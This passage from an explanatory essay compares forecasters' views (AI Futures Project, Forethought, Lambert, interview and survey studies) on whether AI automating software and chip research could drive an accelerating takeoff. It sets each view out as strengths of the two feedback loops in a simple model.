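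The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) also puts software first, but its developers, Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, are less sure that software suffices. They expect research taste to drive any software explosion. In their median case, with improvements in taste alone, each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the last, which corresponds to an r of roughly 0.8 in the simple model. Taste alone makes progress accelerate in 38% of their simulations. The later *TasteVal* measurements suggest a higher share.

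A forecaster who expects the software loop to cross the threshold on its own must believe that f_S r_S exceeds 1 on a nearly fixed stock of chips, but need not assume anything about r_H. If r_S is only slightly above 1, AI must do almost all of the research. Useful experiments must also need less compute as software improves. Ord adds that a period of faster-than-exponential progress would probably end once companies could no longer shorten each cycle of the loop, a limit that neither r_S nor r_H measures. This favours software, whose cycles are shorter to begin with.

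### Forecasters who give chips and wider automation more weight

Lifland's personal forecast shows how much hardware can change the odds. His model covers only software research and treats growth in computing as an outside input. He considers the time from an AI system that can replace a project's entire coding staff to one that is far better than the best people at almost all intellectual tasks.

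| Time between the two systems | Model | Lifland's own view |
|---|---|---|
| Less than one year | 26% | 30% |
| One to three years | 17% | 30% |
| More than three years | 57% | 40% |

His two main reasons for the changes are that AI will also automate chip research, chip production and the general economy, and that AI projects with abundant labour can shift to research that needs less computing. The first reason matters mostly after the first year, because hardware takes longer to respond. Lifland thinks automating hardware and the economy makes a takeoff within three years more likely when taste alone is too weak to sustain acceleration. Kokotajlo likewise moves some probability from slower to faster takeoffs.

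This is close to the joint condition, with a deadline added. If the software loop has a strength of 0.8, as the median case very roughly suggests, the hardware loop must supply more than 0.2. At r_H = 5, AI would need to do only a little over 4% of chip research, which is easy to believe. It is harder to believe that the resulting chips will arrive within three years and before the returns to software research have fallen. Lifland's adjustment also covers chip production and the wider economy, so it isn't an estimate of r_H.

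*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* provides another argument that better chips would help, although it models software alone. It finds that efficiency, which determines how much research AI does with a fixed stock of computing, is more likely to be the bottleneck than capability. Returns to efficiency are lower than returns to capability in 80% of the draws from its uncertain estimates. Better chips relieve this bottleneck by providing more computing.

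Davidson and colleagues also partly belong in this group. They think the chip loop is more likely than the software loop to sustain acceleration on its own, although Forethought expects the software loop to start first. Someone could therefore expect software to determine the first year of takeoff and chips to determine whether it continues.

### Sceptics

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, argues in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* that AI will become central to building AI without causing a fast takeoff. He expects progress to look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight because of three kinds of friction:

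- AI systems are good at improving a single measure, such as a model's error on a test set, but the best researchers make many ideas work together. Lambert says that more than 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training a model lies in the last 1–3% of performance.
- Adding agents brings diminishing returns, because similar models propose similar solutions and people have to direct them. A researcher can gain a lot from three or four agents, but few people could think of 300 tasks a day for them.
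- People in AI companies compete for computing and decide which projects get it. Lambert considers this a small brake on progress, but one that better models will never remove.

In the model, the first friction keeps f_S below 1, and the second lowers λ or caps parallel work. What they imply for r_S depends on what Lambert means by linear. If he means that software quality grows linearly, a fully automated loop on fixed chips produces that when r_S is 0.5 and λ is 1. If he means that scores grow linearly on an index that rises with the logarithm of effective compute, then effective compute grows exponentially, which is possible with a much stronger loop or with steady growth in computing.

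Lambert expected 2026 to feel like a huge step, so METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in pace doesn't refute him. His view allows for a one-time jump to a faster pace, but not for several years of rising pace. He discusses only AI model research, so to rule out a joint explosion he would also have to believe that similar frictions hold back chip research. If the software loop has a strength of 0.5 and r_H is 5, AI's weight in chip research would have to stay below 10% to prevent a joint explosion. That is plausible today, when AI helps mainly with design, but a bold forecast for the long run.

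Other researchers share parts of this scepticism. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Only two clearly dismissed the idea of recursive self-improvement, but interviewees raised technical doubts about explosive growth in 16 interviews. They cited computing power as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in five. Researchers at leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles.

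These counts can't be turned into odds that r exceeds 1. The interviewers defined an intelligence explosion as a process in which each AI system builds the next one faster, "resulting in exponential growth". This definition doesn't clearly separate a loop at the threshold from one above it. The sample wasn't random either: Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and ten of the 25 who took part came through referrals and professional contacts. The most common doubt, about computing, applies mainly to the software loop alone and weakens if AI also improves chips.

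Larger panels have not supplied the missing probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a survey from late 2025 on how AI might affect research, but its highlights include no probability for either loop. The median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% at the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one quarter's problems soon after the survey closed. This is a reason to treat cautious forecasts with care, though forecasters who correctly predict what AI can do could still disagree about the returns to research. METR (2025) ran a pilot survey of eight experts and ten superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) partly because people interpret the same measurements of AI's research ability very differently.

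### What each position implies about the two returns

The table shows the forecasters' positions as strengths of the two loops. The numbers are illustrative, and the forecasters did not state them in this form.

| Position | Software loop (f_S r_S) | Hardware loop (f_H r_H) |
|---|---|---|
| Software causes the explosion alone | Above 1 with nearly fixed chips | Any value |
| Software starts it and chips sustain it | Below 1, for example 0.8 | Above 0.2, with chips arriving before software returns fall |
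| Chip research would be enough alone | Any value | Above 1, so AI does more than 20% of chip research if r_H = 5 |
| Neither loop nor both together suffice | Well below 1, for example 0.5 | Below 0.5, so AI does less than 10% of chip research if r_H = 5 |

The last view requires both low returns to software research and a limit on how much of chip research AI can do. If r_H is 5, at least 90% of chip research must continue to depend on people, equipment and materials that AI labour can't replace. If r_H is 2, the value left after removing Forethought's most doubtful adjustment, AI could supply up to a quarter of chip research and the two loops would still fall short.
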